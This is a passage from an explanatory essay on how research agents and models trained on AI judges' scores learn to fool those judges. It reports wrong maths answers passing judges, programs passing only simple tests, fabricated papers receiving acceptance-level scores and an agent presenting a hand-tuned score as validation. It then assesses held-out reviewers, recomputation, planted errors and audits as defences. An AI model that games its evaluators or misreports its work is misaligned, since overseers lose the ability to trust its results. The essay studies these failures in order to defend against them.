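A more capable judge may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the scores they gave kept rising while the larger judge's began to fall. When they reasoned first, the larger judge's scores rose too, but largely because the trained models had learned to produce answers that fooled it. Those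 answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training.

The two kinds of small judge had agreed with the larger judge to a fairly similar degree before anyone trained a model on their scores. A reviewer's results on a fixed benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how reliable its scores will remain once a model is trained to raise them. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) found that better task results went with higher AI reviewer scores on four of five tasks, but it warns that such scores can be overfit like any other metric.

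Weng and colleagues did train their paper writer on simulated reviewer scores. The average score was 5.36 with this training and 5.12 without it, a much smaller gain than selection produced. To save time, they had the writer make up its experimental results during training. The simulated reviewer had no real results to check, so the training could reward papers only for how sound they looked.

Nobody appears to have counted p-hacking, forking paths or data leakage in a research agent's papers before and after training it on a reviewer's scores. The studies of maths answers and programs make it likely that such training would hide some flaws, but they don't show how many, or whether it would also remove others. Their results fit Bowkis and colleagues' argument that optimisation pressure concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

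Across 100 research tasks, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found no record of an agent deliberately exploiting its judge, but the agents never saw the judge's criteria. In the closest case, an agent presented a favourable score as validation although it had chosen the tested model's key setting by hand. In *BadScientist*, however, reviewer models gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, often while also flagging problems with the papers' integrity.

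### A held-out reviewer

A journal can keep one reviewer away from the authors and use it only on the finished papers. Suppose it reads the 705 papers that passed, catches 75% of the flaws outside the first reviewer's blind spots, and rejects 10% of sound papers. The benefit depends on how many of the 75 remaining flaws it is also blind to:

| Remaining flaws in shared blind spots | Flawed papers left | Sound papers left | Flawed share |
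|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 567 | 3.2% |
| 50 of 75 | 56 | 567 | 9.0% |
| All 75 | 75 | 567 | 11.7% |

If the reviewers share every blind spot, the second one makes the flawed share slightly worse, since it removes only sound papers.

Choosing a reviewer from another company does not guarantee independence. In Zhou's maths experiment, two judges that had played no part in training a model accepted more of its wrong answers after the training. The Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and the Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Zhou then trained a model to satisfy judges from three families at once. A larger judge, which was not used in this training but came from one of the same families, accepted 56% of wrong answers before it and 85% after.

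If the guiding reviewer's scores rise while the held-out reviewer's do not, the writer is probably exploiting the guiding reviewer. If both rise, the research may have improved, or both reviewers may be missing the same flaws.

A held-out reviewer also stops being held out once authors can respond to it. If they revise until both it and the original reviewer approve, the two act as one reviewer with fewer blind spots than either has alone.

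### Recomputation

A better explanation is less likely to get a flawed paper past a program that recalculates results, because rewording cannot remove a mismatch between the reported numbers and the data or logs. Suppose 30 of the 75 remaining flaws produce such a mismatch, and the program finds all 30. That leaves 45 flawed papers out of 675, or 6.7%.

The other 45 flaws get past the reviewer because the reported numbers are correct. For example, a p-value can match the data exactly even if the agent chose the analysis for its p-value. Measuring that kind of selection requires replaying the agent.

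A model can also learn to pass a deterministic check without doing the work correctly if the check covers only part of what matters. In their programming experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model on whether its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests, including new tests that the human judges wrote. A research agent trained to pass a fixed list of recalculations could likewise produce papers that pass all of them but contain errors elsewhere.

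A reviewer model can still recompute an answer when there is no program to run. Zhou told a judge model to recalculate each answer and reject it if unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could already solve these problems, but seeing the other answer had biased its judgment.

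Committing to a solution first helps only if the judge is good enough at the task. On the programming problems, it narrowed the gap for a larger judge from 38 to 23 points, but slightly widened it for the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A reviewer of research could likewise analyse the data before reading the paper's conclusion. But two sound analyses can disagree, so a different answer would justify investigating further but wouldn't prove a flaw.

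### Planted errors and random audits

A journal could secretly plant errors in some drafts each month to see whether its reviewer still catches 75% of them. A drop would be a clear warning, but a steady rate would not show that the reviewer still catches real flaws, because the planted errors stay the same while the research changes. If training has changed the research so that all 300 of its real flaws are ones the reviewer can't detect, the reviewer will miss them all, even if it still catches 75% of the planted errors.

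It is therefore safer to test the agent's output against answers that neither the agent nor the reviewer has seen. Zhou found the 74-point gap this way, using a hidden answer key. For statistical research, a journal could give agents datasets that contain no effect and count how many approved papers report one. This test fails if the agent recognises the data and behaves more carefully than usual.

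Random human audits need no answer key. Suppose people audit 100 of the 705 papers and recognise half of the flaws. They will find about five if 10% of the papers are flawed. If revision has removed complaints without repairing flaws, so that 30% are flawed, they will find about 15 and notice the change. Most of the flawed papers would still remain, because nobody would have checked the other 605.

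An audit can miss a rise in the share of flawed papers if training also makes flaws harder for people to see. In the last row of the first table, 32% of the papers are flawed. If the auditors now recognised only a sixth of those flaws, they would again find about five in 100 papers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured a smaller fall. People recognised about 70% of wrong programs before the model's training and 52% after it. With a fall of that size, an audit would still reveal that the flawed share had tripled.

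### Retraining the reviewer

The reviewer can be retrained on the flaws that audits uncover. Suppose 50 of the 75 missed flaws are of one kind, and the retrained reviewer catches all flaws of that kind. Of the next 1,000 similar drafts, it would pass 655, and 25 of those (3.8%) would be flawed. If the writer then trains on the new reviewer's scores, its flaws can shift to kinds the reviewer still misses, and the auditors have to start again.

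Retraining also depends on who labels the flaws. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho et al., 2026) trained a reviewer on about 23,000 criticisms that people and GPT-5.2 had made of conference papers. GPT-5.4 decided which criticisms were correct and serious. Three human experts agreed with it about as well as they agreed with one another, so the labels seem reasonable. But part of the reward is for covering the criticisms GPT-5.4 accepted, which can't include a flaw that both the human reviewers and GPT-5.2 missed, so the new reviewer could learn to miss the same kinds of flaws.

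Changing a judge's instructions may achieve even less. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser had learned to satisfy a judge instead of doing its task better. After six rounds of changes, a judge of code quality matched the experts' labels on only 28 of 54 collections of code. The only change that clearly helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score.

Each update can also introduce new mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one way to limit this, which is to compare every new version of a judge against fixed rules on questions whose answers a program can check. This protects against drift on those questions, but not on judgements that no rule can settle, such as whether an exclusion was reasonable.

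Audits and retraining also need people who are willing to do careful work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this willingness with a mathematical model. Authors in the model either explore or write for acceptance, and reviewers either check carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. Suppose that writing for acceptance is the better strategy once 40% of reviews are quick, and that quick reviewing is the better strategy once half of authors write for acceptance. If both shares are below these thresholds, exploration and careful review reinforce each other, but if both are above them, the field settles, without anyone choosing it, into quick reviews of papers written to pass them.

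The model is theoretical and does not estimate where any real field stands. In the model, a small reform can fail once the bad cycle is established, because a reviewer who starts checking carefully bears the burden alone. Temporary funding for careful audits can have a lasting effect if it continues until careful reviewing and exploratory research sustain each other again.
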